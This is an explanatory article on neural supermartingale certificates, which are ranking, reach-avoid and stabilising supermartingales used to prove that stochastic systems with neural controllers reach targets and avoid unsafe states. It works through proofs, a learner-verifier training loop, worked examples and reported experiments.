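# Neural supermartingale certificates for verifying stochastic neural control systems

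## What a ranking supermartingale proves about a randomly disturbed system

A neural supermartingale certificate is a neural network, V, that serves as a proof about a control system subject to random disturbances. V assigns a number to each state of the system. If V falls on average at every step while the system is outside a chosen target region, then the system reaches that region with probability 1. Variants of the method prove other properties, such as reaching a target with at least a stated probability while avoiding unsafe states.

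Such proofs are needed mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to control a machine by trial and error. This training raises the average reward, but a controller with a high average can still cause occasional disasters. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021; published at AAAI 2022) introduced the method for neural controllers. The method is attractive because it reduces a question about a whole, possibly endless run to a question about single steps (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*).

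### The system and the property

The systems in question move in discrete time steps. At step t the system is in a state x(t), which is a list of numbers such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. A policy π, here a neural network, maps the state to an action. The next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance ω(t):

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), ω(t))

The function f describes the physics. The disturbance at each step is an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution d. Given f, π and d, each starting state x₀ determines a probability distribution over infinite trajectories.

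Lechner and colleagues set out to prove almost-sure asymptotic stability. A target region has this property if, from every starting state, the distance between x(t) and the region tends to zero with probability 1 ("almost surely"). Trajectories that don't converge to the region may exist, but together they have probability zero, like an endless run of heads from a fair coin.

The proof makes several assumptions, mostly so that a computer can check V. The state space is compact (closed and bounded), so a finite grid can cover it. Both f and π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant L, any two inputs a distance r apart give outputs at most L·r apart. Networks built from the usual activation functions (ReLU, sigmoid, tanh) satisfy this. The distribution d is known and its components are independent, which makes averages over the disturbance computable.

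The meaning of the proof depends on two assumptions about the target region. First, the region must have an interior, so it cannot be a single point. For example, in one of the 2021 paper's test systems, the policy brings the state to rest at a point when there is no noise, but with noise the state keeps jittering around that point. Second, the region must be closed under the dynamics, meaning that if a state is inside it, the next state is also inside it under any possible disturbance.

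The second requirement assumes that the system cannot leave the region, so proving stability only requires proving that the system reaches it. Lechner and colleagues defend the assumption as realistic, since dynamics tend to be weak near a stable point and earlier work on undisturbed systems made similar assumptions. A year later, some of the same researchers questioned it in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), using the example of balancing a pendulum upright. Small disturbances can always tip the pendulum, so assuming that it stays up means assuming that a balancing controller already exists. The paper introduces a stronger certificate for regions that the system can leave.

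### Why simulation and Lyapunov functions fall short

Running the system many times on a computer gives weaker evidence than a proof. If 10,000 runs from one starting state all succeed, the true failure probability could still be about 0.03% at 95% confidence, and the runs guarantee nothing about the infinitely many other starting states. A finite run also cannot show whether a system that has not arrived after a million steps is slow or will never arrive. Even for a single step, an average over sampled disturbances only estimates the true average, so Lechner and colleagues rule out sampling for checking V.

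Since the nineteenth century, control theory has had a way to prove that a system without randomness settles. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative function of the state that decreases at every step until the system settles, much as the energy of a damped pendulum does. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, stressed that a local calculation, one step from each state, gives a conclusion about the system's whole future.

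The plain method fails under random disturbances, because a gust of wind or a patch of ice can push the system away from its target and make V rise. Kushner noted in the 1965 report *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls* that these functions do not fall monotonically along an individual random path. For many systems, no function V is guaranteed to fall under the worst possible disturbance. Such a function would prove that every trajectory reaches the target, but a robot that may slip backwards at any step has at least one trajectory on which it slips every time.

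The solution is to require only that V fall on average. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its current value. Kushner compares it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game, where the gambler can win any given round but the odds are never in his favour. If V(x(t)) is a nonnegative supermartingale, a classical theorem guarantees that it converges to some value almost surely. This does not prove that the system reaches its target, because a nonnegative constant function meets the same conditions for every system.

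### The definition and its origin in program analysis

Computer scientists have long proved that a program's loop terminates by finding a ranking function, a quantity that starts positive and falls with each pass through the loop. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, extended the idea to programs that draw random numbers. In one of their examples, a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare. In each pass the tortoise moves 1 unit, while the hare either stays put or, with probability 1/2, jumps a random distance between 0 and 10. The loop ends when the hare overtakes the tortoise. In the worst case this never happens, but the hare moves 2.5 units per pass on average and the tortoise 1, so the gap shrinks by 1.5 in expectation, which is enough to prove that the loop ends with probability 1. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan presented their rule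 as a generalisation of older ones, including F. G. Foster's 1953 theorem about random processes on discrete states.

Lechner and colleagues carried the definition over to control. A ranking supermartingale (RSM) for a target region is a continuous function V on the state space that meets two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- There is a number ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the target region.

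The inequality in the second condition is called the expected decrease condition. It averages over only the disturbance ω, with the state x fixed, so it concerns a single step from a single state. Inside the target region, V only needs to be nonnegative. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) restates this definition and treats its own certificate for Markov decision processes as a special case of it.

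### The proof

Let T be the first step at which the system is inside the target region, with T infinite if it never gets there. Stop the clock at T, so that V keeps the value it had on arrival. At step i the expected value of V then falls by at least ε if the system is still outside and stays the same otherwise. Averaged over all trajectories, the fall at step i is at least ε·P(T > i). Adding up the first n steps gives

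0 ≤ V(x₀) − ε·[P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n−1)]

The left side is zero because V is never negative. The sum in brackets therefore never exceeds V(x₀)/ε, however large n becomes. For a random whole number such as T, the infinite sum of P(T > i) is exactly its mean, so

E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε

The expected time to reach the target is finite, so the system reaches it almost surely from every starting state. Because the system cannot then leave, the target is almost surely asymptotically stable.

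The argument used only nonnegativity and the expected decrease. Compactness and the Lipschitz constants matter when a computer has to confirm the expected decrease at infinitely many states.

A ranking supermartingale (RSM) proves more than almost-sure arrival at the target, because it also bounds the average arrival time. Some stable systems therefore have no RSM. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan gave the example of a counter that starts at 10 and goes up or down by 1 with equal probability until it falls below zero. The counter almost surely falls below zero, but its mean time to do so is infinite, so no RSM exists. If a step down is slightly more likely than a step up, the counter itself is an RSM. Abate et al. (2021), who trained neural RSMs for a class of programs shortly before the work on control, treat termination in finite mean time as a separate property, called positive almost-sure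 termination.

### Comparison with Kushner's stochastic Lyapunov function

Lechner and colleagues compared their certificate with one that control theory already had for random systems, Kushner's stochastic Lyapunov function. This function is zero on the target region and positive outside it. Outside the region, its expected next value must be strictly below its current value, but not by any fixed margin ε.

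The zero condition makes such a function hard to learn. A network would have to output exactly zero throughout the target and a positive number everywhere else, but training by gradient descent gives only approximate values. An RSM has no such condition. Even nonnegativity is easy to ensure, because a continuous function on a compact space has a minimum, and adding a large enough constant to V raises that minimum above zero without changing any of the decreases.

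Because an RSM must decrease in expectation by a fixed margin, some systems that converge have none. For example, if a system halves its distance to the target at every step, that distance is a valid stochastic Lyapunov function and the system converges. But it never enters the target, so T is infinite and no RSM can exist. This limitation is small in practice, because the system enters a slightly larger target after finitely many steps. Kushner's 1965 report also suggests enlarging the target when mean times are infinite.

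Stochastic Lyapunov functions could already bound the mean stabilisation time, provided they decrease by a fixed margin. Kushner's 1974 paper states that if the expected decrease is at least ε outside a set, the average time to return to the set is at most V(x)/ε, and the 1965 report proves the corresponding result for controlled systems in continuous time. A Lyapunov function without a margin gives no such bound. Lechner and colleagues also claimed in 2021 to have the first method to bound the stabilisation time, and said that stochastic Lyapunov functions do not bound it, which is too strong for the mean. Their paper's advance was a procedure for learning V as a neural network for a neural policy, together with a sharper bound on long delays.

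### How likely is a long delay?

A bound on the mean leaves open how often the system takes far longer than average. Markov's inequality gives a quick answer. A nonnegative quantity with mean m is at least t with probability at most m/t, so

P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(x₀)/(ε·t)

This shrinks slowly: to halve the bound, one has to wait twice as long.

Azuma's inequality does much better when V cannot change much in one step. It applies to any supermartingale that changes by at most b per step, and it bounds the probability of a rise of r or more over n steps by exp(−r²/(2nb²)). To use it, add the expected decrease back in. Let Y(t) be the value of V plus ε for every step taken so far, with both frozen at time T. Y is still a supermartingale. If the system has not arrived before step t, then Y(t) is at least ε·t, which means that Y has risen by at least ε·t − V(x₀), against the odds. If V changes by at most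 c per step, Y changes by at most c + ε, and for t above V(x₀)/ε

P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(ε·t − V(x₀))² / (2t(c + ε)²))

Lechner and colleagues multiply out the square and drop a factor smaller than 1, which leaves the form in their theorem:

P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(ε·V(x₀)/(c + ε)²) · exp(−t·ε²/(2(c + ε)²))

The theorem mistakenly defines c as the largest distance the state can move in one step, but the proof in the supplement uses c to bound the change in V. The two quantities agree only if V changes no faster than the state does. In general, if L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V and the state moves by at most Δ in one step, the right value is c = L_V·Δ. Ansaripour and colleagues bound the one-step change of V this way. The correction can matter a good deal for a steep network, because the exponent contains c squared.

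### A robot on a slope

Giacobbe and colleagues use an example small enough to work by hand. A robot starts at distance 10 from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 forward with probability 3/4, or it slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4, and it stops for good once its distance is 1 or less. (In their full example a steeper stretch makes slipping more likely; here the slope is even.)

The distance itself, V(x) = x, is never negative, and its expected change per step is −0.01 · 3/4 + 0.01 · 1/4 = −0.005. So V is an RSM with ε = 0.005, and the robot reaches its target almost surely, in a mean time of at most 10/0.005 = 2,000 steps. The robot can slide back any distance, so its state space is not compact, but the proof does not require compactness.

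The true mean is 1,800 steps, because the robot has 9 units to cover at an average of 0.005 per step. The bound is 200 steps higher because the chosen V still equals 1 when the robot stops, so the bound includes steps for one more unit of distance that the robot never travels. With V(x) = x − 1, which is also nonnegative at every distance the robot can reach from its starting point, the bound is exactly 9/0.005 = 1,800.

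For the probability of a long delay, V changes by at most c = 0.01 per step, the same as the state, so the slip in the theorem does no harm here. With V(x) = x the bounds are:

| Probability that the robot needs at least | Markov | Azuma, as in the theorem | Azuma, before the simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 steps | 0.80 | no information | 0.004 |
| 4,200 steps | 0.48 | 0.000015 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
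| 6,000 steps | 0.33 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |

The simplified form gives no information until t passes 2V(x₀)/ε, which is 4,000 steps here, because its right-hand side is at least 1 until then. The line before it in the proof becomes informative at 2,000 steps, so it is the better choice for setting a deadline. All of these bounds are conservative. For this walk, the standard deviation of the arrival time can be calculated directly and is only about 73 steps, so a delay to even 2,500 steps would be extremely unlikely.

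## Training a certificate and checking it

The distance to the target served as a ranking supermartingale for the robot on a slope, but it is rarely possible to find such a function by hand for a neural policy steering a nonlinear system. Lechner and colleagues therefore train a neural network to act as V and then prove that it meets the conditions. They alternate between two programs, a learner that produces a candidate V by gradient descent and a verifier that either proves the candidate valid or returns counterexamples, which are states where the verifier's check fails.

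Similar loops exist for systems without randomness, where an off-the-shelf solver can act as the verifier. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. The formula describes a state that breaks the certificate's conditions, so the certificate is valid if the solver finds that no such state exists. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* why this does not carry over to random systems. The solver would need an explicit formula for the expected value of V after a random step, and nobody knows whether one exists for neural networks in general.

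### The loop in order

The 2021 version takes a fixed policy π and runs as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the part of the state space outside the target region. The mesh τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point.
2. From each grid point, simulate N random next states.
3. Train V on a loss that penalises every grid point where V does not fall far enough, on average, over the simulated next states.
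4. At each grid point, compute a guaranteed upper bound on the expected value of V one step later. Check that this bound lies below the present value of V by more than a margin τ·K.
5. If every grid point passes, return "almost surely asymptotically stable". Otherwise simulate N more next states from each failing grid point and go back to step 3.
6. If time runs out, return "unknown".

The simulated next states are used only to train V. The experiments used 20 per grid point, which gives a rough estimate of each average, so the learner may produce a V that only seems to fall on average. Step 4 uses no samples, so a poor candidate wastes time but cannot lead to a false certificate.

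An answer of "unknown" may mean that the policy is unstable, but it can also occur because training went badly, the network is too small, the grid is too coarse, or the system converges without having an RSM. The loop is also not guaranteed to make steady progress. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that gradient descent may miss the best V and that a new candidate can be worse than the last one.

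In the 2021 version, a counterexample adds little to the training data, because the failing state is already on the grid and the extra samples only improve the estimate of the average there. Ansaripour and colleagues instead add the failing states themselves to the training set, which gives those states more weight in the next round.

### Why finitely many grid points are enough

The verifier checks the expected decrease condition at finitely many grid points and uses Lipschitz continuity to extend the result to the infinitely many states where the condition must hold. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and V. Each state x outside the target region has a grid point x̃ within distance τ.

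- The policy's actions at the two states differ by at most L_π·τ. Under the same disturbance, the next states therefore differ by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ.
- The expected next value of V from x is thus higher than the one from x̃ by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ.
- The present value V(x) is lower than V(x̃) by at most L_V·τ.

Between x̃ and x, the expected decrease can therefore shrink by at most the sum of the last two amounts, which is τ·K with

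K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)

This is why the verifier checks the following at every grid point:

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), ω))] < V(x̃) − τ·K

Suppose that all grid points pass, and let ε be the smallest amount by which the expected decrease in V at any grid point exceeds the margin. Since the grid has finitely many points, ε is greater than zero, and V falls in expectation by at least ε at every state outside the target, which is the condition an RSM has to meet.

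The verifier does not check that V is nonnegative, because adding a constant m to V can always make it nonnegative without changing the expected decrease. Stability can be proved without knowing m, but m is needed to bound the mean arrival time, which is at most (V(x₀) + m)/ε.

This check is more cautious than necessary for the robot on the slope. With V(x) = x, both L_V and L_f equal 1. The robot always tries to go forward, so L_π is 0 and K is 2. V falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the mesh must be below 0.0025, which means about 1,800 grid points between distances 1 and 10. Checking one point would be enough, because the expected fall is the same everywhere. K allows for a worst case in which moving from x̃ to x lowers V but raises its expected next value, which can't happen on the slope because both change in the same direction.

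The mesh size depends on how far V is expected to fall relative to its steepness. Multiplying V by 10 would not allow a coarser mesh, because the expected decrease and K would both grow tenfold.

### Bounding the average of a neural network

Step 4 needs a guaranteed upper bound on an average over all possible disturbances. The verifier splits the disturbance space into cells N₁, …, N_k. For each cell it computes a number u_i that V cannot exceed after a step with any disturbance from that cell. It then weights each number by the probability of its cell:

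E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ P(N₁)·u₁ + P(N₂)·u₂ + … + P(N_k)·u_k

Interval bound propagation computes the numbers u_i by passing ranges of inputs through the network layer by layer. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b + 1), with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, the sum inside lies between −1 and 3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 3, and the next layer takes that range as its input. The final range always contains every possible output, but it is often too wide because the calculation ignores how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons always have equal outputs between 0 and 3, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −3 and 3.

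Smaller cells give narrower ranges and a tighter bound. The experiments used triangular noise ω, which lies between −1 and 1 and is most likely near 0. If the value of V after a step were ω², its true average would be about 0.17. Four equal cells would give an upper bound of 0.44, eight would give 0.27 and sixteen would give 0.21.

The formula in the 2021 paper differs slightly from the one given here because it weights every cell by the volume of the largest cell. The two formulas agree if the cells are equal in size and the disturbance is uniform between 0 and 1 in each component. A change of variables can make any continuous disturbance uniform in this way, and Lechner and colleagues use it to handle disturbances without a maximum size. The change of variables works on one component at a time, which is one reason the method assumes independent components. *Learning Control Policies for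 Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) describes the weighting by probability explicitly.

Lechner and colleagues tested how tight the bound is in practice on a pendulum system, using a V that had already passed the check. They computed the bound at 100 random states and compared it with the average of V over 1,000 simulated next states. Even a modest number of cells gave a tight bound, and the gap closed as the cells shrank. Sampling is acceptable here because it only measures tightness, while interval arithmetic guarantees that the bound is valid.

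### The loss function

The learner minimises a sum of two parts. The first part is an average over all grid points x of

max(mean of V over the sampled next states − V(x) + τ·K, 0)

A grid point adds nothing to the loss if the sampled mean is below V(x) by at least the margin. Otherwise, it adds the shortfall. In the experiments, the learner used τ = 0.1 in this margin, although the verifier's mesh was 10 to 50 times smaller. The larger margin allowed for the looseness of the bound on the expected value.

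Lechner and colleagues proved that if V passes the verifier's check and is not too steep, its loss tends to zero as the number of samples grows. The converse is false, because a constant V has L_V = 0 and hence K = 0, so every grid point adds zero to the loss, but the verifier rejects it at every grid point because V must fall by strictly more than the margin.

The second part of the loss penalises large Lipschitz constants, since a steep V or a steep policy makes K large. In the linear system of the 2022 experiments, L_f is 1. If L_π were 3 and L_V were 8, K would be 40, and with a mesh of 0.002 V would have to fall by more than 0.08 per step on average. A V that fell equally fast with half the steepness would pass on a grid twice as coarse. The reach-avoid paper by Žikelić and colleagues gives the penalty for a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_n as

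max(‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_n‖ − ρ, 0)

Here ‖W‖ is the largest column sum of absolute weights, which is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU units never stretch distances, so the product is a Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The penalty is zero up to the threshold ρ and grows beyond it.

The 2021 paper has the two terms inside the penalty in reverse order, which would penalize small Lipschitz constants. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the stated aim in the surrounding text is to keep the constant below a threshold, the theorem about the loss requires that reading, and the group's later papers use the opposite sign.

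### The experiments of 2022

The two test systems in the AAAI 2022 paper had only two state variables each. One was a linear system with its control input clipped to between −1 and 1. The other was an inverted pendulum that a motor had to balance upright, with noise on both its angle and its angular velocity. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and V had one. The state space contained all states whose coordinates have absolute values that sum to at most 0.5, and the target region contained those with a sum of at most 0.2.

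| System | Rounds of the loop | Mesh τ | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 4 | 0.002 | 559 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.01 | 176 seconds |

On a square grid, these meshes correspond to roughly 105,000 and 4,200 points, before any local refinement. The computer had four processor cores and one consumer graphics card. For each system, the time given is for the faster of two grid-refinement settings. With the slower setting, the linear system took 3,007 seconds and the pendulum took 2,020. Neither setting was faster for both systems. Small changes in procedure could therefore change the running time by a factor of five to eleven, even in two dimensions.

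Lechner and colleagues had also trained the policies with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants, so the results concern policies prepared for verification. An ordinary policy with a much larger L_π would need a finer grid.

### Training the policy together with V

If the given policy does not stabilise the system, training cannot produce a valid V. Lechner and colleagues suggested also adjusting the policy's weights by gradient descent on the same loss. The verifier is unchanged, so passing it still proves that the policy stabilises the system. However, the loss rewards only stability, so the trained policy may perform its task less well than before.

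In *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on the linear system. They first pre-trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a reward of 1 inside the target region and 0 elsewhere. They then ran the loop, either freezing the policy or training it jointly with V. Without pre-training, neither method produced a certificate. The table shows the results for longer pre-training, with ten random seeds per setting.

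| PPO iterations beforehand | Certified with frozen policy | Certified with joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 30 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Pre-training accounted for most of the improvement. Joint training helped in only 3 of the 40 runs, or 3 of the 15 in which the frozen policy had failed. The experiment used one simple system and ten seeds per setting, so the size of that benefit is uncertain, but the failures from a random start are clear. The group's later loops still pre-train the policy with PPO and then adjust it and V together. Ansaripour and colleagues also train both networks jointly, and their method returns no policy if time runs out.

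By 2023 the group had applied the loop to three certificates: RSMs, stochastic barrier functions (which prove that a system avoids an unsafe region with a stated probability) and reach-avoid supermartingales. Chatterjee and colleagues presented the loop as a general framework for verifying a fixed policy, training a new one or repairing a faulty one. Only the certificate's conditions change between cases, along with the loss and checks that depend on them.

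They also conjectured that the framework extends to other certificates if the state space is compact and the conditions are inequalities between values, or expected values, of Lipschitz continuous functions. It is plausible that such certificates could be checked this way, because the grid argument requires little more than Lipschitz continuity. Experiments would be needed to show whether training would find them.

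### Finding out why a check fails

Two common causes of failure are that V does not decrease in expectation at some grid points and that the margin τ·K is too large. Repeating the check without the margin separates them. If the expected next value of V is below its current value at every grid point, but V fails the full check, the margin is too large. A finer mesh or a stronger Lipschitz penalty reduces the margin. More disturbance cells can also help, because a loose bound on the expected value understates the decrease.

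If V fails even the weaker test at some state, a finer grid will not help, and the learner has to change V or the policy. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore stop refining the grid at such a state and return it as a counterexample. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses a similar rule in a newer version of the loop. Its verifier refines the grid around failing points, but stops as soon as it finds one "hard violation" and returns all the failing points to the learner.

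V can fail to be a certificate even when the training loss is close to zero. In one run by Žikelić and colleagues, with a policy pre-trained for 20 iterations, V met the decrease condition everywhere except at a single point near a corner of the state space. The loss was low because one failing point hardly affects an average over the whole grid. V cannot decrease from the state where it is lowest, so a valid V must have its minimum inside the target region. If the minimum lies elsewhere, V is not a certificate, even if it meets the condition at every other point. Moving the minimum can require changing both networks over the entire state space, which gradient descent is unlikely to do. In their reach-avoid paper, Žikelić and colleagues add a loss term that pushes the minimum of V into the target, and they found that it sometimes kept the policy from drifting away from its objective.

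Simulating a few hundred steps from many starting states often reveals a poor starting policy before the loop begins. If many of the runs do not end in the target region, the results on the linear system suggest doing more PPO training rather than more rounds of the loop.

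## Certifying reach-avoid tasks and other specifications

A ranking supermartingale proves that a system reaches its target, but not that it avoids unsafe states on the way. For example, a car that arrives with probability 1 may still leave its lane before arriving. A reach-avoid task specifies a set of initial states, a target set, an unsafe set that does not overlap the target, and a probability p. From every initial state, the system must reach the target without first entering the unsafe set, with probability at least p. Žikelić and colleagues introduced a certificate for such tasks, the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), at AAAI 2023.

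### The four conditions

A RASM is a continuous function V on the state space that meets four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1−p) for every unsafe state x.
- There is a number ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the target at which V(x) ≤ 1/(1−p).

For p = 0.9, the threshold 1/(1−p) is 10. V starts at 1 or less and must rise at least tenfold before the system can enter the unsafe set, although it falls on average at every step. V does not have to fall on average at states where it exceeds the threshold, because every trajectory that reaches them already counts as a failure in the proof.

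### The proof

The proof rests on an inequality for any nonnegative supermartingale X and any λ > 0:

P(sup X ≥ λ) ≤ E[X₀]/λ

If Kushner's gambler enters an unfair game with 1 euro and cannot borrow, the chance of ever holding 10 euros is at most 1 in 10. More generally, suppose the gambler quits on first reaching λ. Quitting cannot make an unfair game favourable, so the expected fortune after n rounds is still at most E[X₀]. The fortune is at least λ if the gambler has quit by then, and nonnegative otherwise. Hence λ·P(quit by round n) ≤ E[X₀], and letting n go to infinity gives the inequality.

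Let λ = 1/(1−p), and define a process that follows V along a trajectory until the system enters the target or V reaches λ. The process then stays at 0 if the system entered the target first, and at λ if V reached λ first. Replacing V with these values can only lower it at that step, so the process is a nonnegative supermartingale, and it falls by at least ε in expectation at each step until one of the two events happens. By the same argument as for an RSM, one of them happens almost surely, after at most 1/ε steps on average. The inequality bounds the probability that V reaches λ first by V(x₀)/λ, which is at most 1 − p. So with probability at least p, the system reaches the target before V reaches λ, and therefore without entering the unsafe set.

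The definition excludes p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1−p) would be infinite and a continuous function on a compact space is bounded. If the unsafe set is empty, the third condition disappears, and requiring the expected decrease everywhere outside the target makes the RASM an RSM. If the target is empty, ε must be zero, since V cannot keep falling by a fixed amount on average forever without becoming negative. The RASM then becomes a stochastic barrier function, which proves only avoidance.

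### A walk on the integers

A small example shows how much the choice of V matters. A walk starts at 5 and moves down by 1 with probability 3/4 or up by 1 with probability 1/4. The target is 0 and the unsafe state is 10.

The simplest candidate is V(x) = x/5. It equals 1 at the start and 2 at the unsafe state, and it falls by 0.1 per step on average. It is a valid RASM, but with a threshold of 2, p is only 50%.

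The function V(x) = 2^(x−5) also equals 1 at the start, but it equals 32 at the unsafe state. Its expected next value is (3/4)·V/2 + (1/4)·2V = (7/8)·V, so it also falls on average. This proves the bound p = 1 − 1/32, or 96.9%.

The true probability follows from the function 3^x, whose expected next value equals its current value. The chance of reaching 10 before 0 is therefore (3⁵ − 1)/(3¹⁰ − 1) = 1/244, which leaves 243/244, or about 99.6%, for success. Any base between 1 and 3 gives a valid RASM, and bases closer to 3 prove more. They also leave less room in the expected decrease:

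| V(x) | Value at the unsafe state | Proved probability | Smallest expected decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/5 | 2 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 2^(x−5) | 32 | 96.9% | 0.008 |
| 2.9^(x−5) | 205 | 99.5% | 0.0002 |

On a continuous state space, the grid check's margin τ·K would have to fit within the values in that last column, so a stronger guarantee tends to require a finer grid.

### The experiments of AAAI 2023

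The learner-verifier loop needs few changes for reach-avoid supermartingales (RASMs). The loss gains two terms, which penalize the worst violations of the conditions on initial and unsafe states. The verifier checks both conditions by bounding V over whole grid cells with interval arithmetic, and it checks the expected decrease only where V may lie below the threshold. The last layer of V uses the softplus function to keep V nonnegative.

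Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with two state variables each. Two were versions of the linear system and the inverted pendulum from the earlier work. In the third, an agent had to reach the centre of a square from its left or right edge without hitting obstacles at the top and bottom. No other method gave such guarantees without a time limit, so they compared RASMs with an adapted RSM. They trained the RSM without considering the unsafe set, rescaled it to be at most 1 on the initial states, and calculated p from its lowest value on the unsafe set.

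For this comparison they pre-trained the policies with 100 iterations of PPO. In a second experiment they used only 20 iterations, to see whether the loop could repair a poor policy. The table gives the highest probability that each method certified within three hours.

| Task | RASM | Adapted RSM | Poor policy, training V alone | Poor policy, training both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | none | 96.7% |
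| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | none | none |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none | none | 80.9% |

The adapted RSM has the same weakness as x/5 in the integer walk, since its training does not push its values up on the unsafe set. Training the policy and V together repaired two of the three poor policies, while training V alone repaired none. The failure on the pendulum is consistent with the earlier finding that the loop needs a reasonable initial policy.

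These percentages are lower bounds, so they don't show which policy is safer. In the linear system, the initial states touch the target and the unsafe strips are more than 1 unit away, while the noise moves each coordinate by at most 0.01 per step. A competent policy would almost never fail there, so the bound probably falls 6.7 percentage points short of 100% because of the shape of V. The repaired policy received a higher bound than the well-trained one.

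The paper also describes how to improve the bound after training by subtracting the minimum of V and rescaling. In the integer walk, this would turn 2^(x−5) into (2^x − 1)/31 and raise the bound from 96.9% to 97.0%. However, the paper's formula takes the new threshold from the lowest value of V on the unsafe set, which may be higher than the threshold used in the check. If it is higher, the new bound is valid only if V also falls in expectation at states where V lies between the two thresholds, which the verifier has not checked.

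### Target regions that the system can leave

Reach-avoid tasks end on arrival, but stability also requires the system to stay. The stronger certificate of Ansaripour and colleagues, published at ATVA 2023, proves this without assuming a closed target region. They call it a stabilising ranking supermartingale (sRSM). Let L_V be a Lipschitz constant of V and Δ the largest distance the state can move in one step. An sRSM is a nonnegative function V with constants ε, M and δ, all positive, such that

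- V falls by at least ε in expectation at every state where V ≥ M.
- V ≥ M + L_V·Δ + δ everywhere outside the target region.

The states where V ≤ M form a core inside the target region. The system reaches this core almost surely, by the RSM argument. One step out of the core can raise V to at most M + L_V·Δ, so the system cannot jump straight out of the target region. It has to climb by at least another δ while V is falling on average. By the inequality used for RASMs, it leaves the region before returning to the core with probability at most

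q = (M + L_V·Δ)/(M + L_V·Δ + δ)

After each departure, the system almost surely returns to the core, so the probability of N departures is at most q^N. If M = 1 and both L_V·Δ and δ are 0.5, then q is 0.75 and the probability of ten departures is at most about 5.6%. Because q is less than 1, q^N tends to zero as N grows, so the system almost surely leaves the core only finitely many times and then stays there.

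An older certificate from program analysis proves the same property, but it also requires V not to rise on average anywhere in the target region. The grid check can confirm only a strict fall on average, which is impossible at V's minimum. An sRSM avoids this problem because it doesn't restrict how V changes inside the core.

Both V and the policy were neural networks, and the test systems were again a linear system and an inverted pendulum with two state variables. The loop succeeded on the linear system in 3,660 seconds with a mesh of 0.0007, and on the pendulum in 2,619 seconds with a mesh of 0.003. However, the target regions covered about 97% of the linear system's states and 98% of the pendulum's, excluding only two strips at the edge of the state space. The experiments therefore proved that the system eventually stops entering those strips, which is a much weaker result than balancing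 a pendulum within a few degrees.

### Composing policies for longer tasks

A single policy and certificate for a task with several stages may be too hard to learn. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) splits such a task into a graph. Each node is a region of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid subtask with its own neural policy and neural RASM. The algorithm works through the graph from the start and searches for the highest probability bound it can certify on each edge. It skips the edges out of any region that it cannot certify as reachable with the required probability. The bound for a route is the product of the bounds on its edges.

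The test system was a square divided into nine rooms, in which an agent subject to random disturbances had to travel between opposite corner rooms without touching a wall. The earlier method, which used one policy for the whole journey, certified nothing. The compositional method found a route of three subtasks with certified probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole journey.

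A guarantee of 33% is weak for a safety proof, although none of the plotted trajectories hit a wall. Errors multiply along a route: to certify 90% over three subtasks, each would need about 96.5%. The paper therefore also derives a better bound from the same kind of function. A multiplicative RASM replaces the fixed decrease ε with a factor γ below 1:

E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ γ·V(x)

V must also stay above some positive number outside the target. Every RASM is a multiplicative RASM for some γ, and the reverse also holds. The improvement comes from the time that the system needs to reach danger. V has to rise from 1 to the threshold λ, and it can rise by at most L_V·Δ per step, so this takes at least N = ⌊(λ−1)/(L_V·Δ)⌋ steps. Dividing V by γ^t at each step t still leaves a supermartingale, and this process must reach at least λ/γ^N before the system can fail. The success probability is therefore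 at least

1 − γ^N/λ

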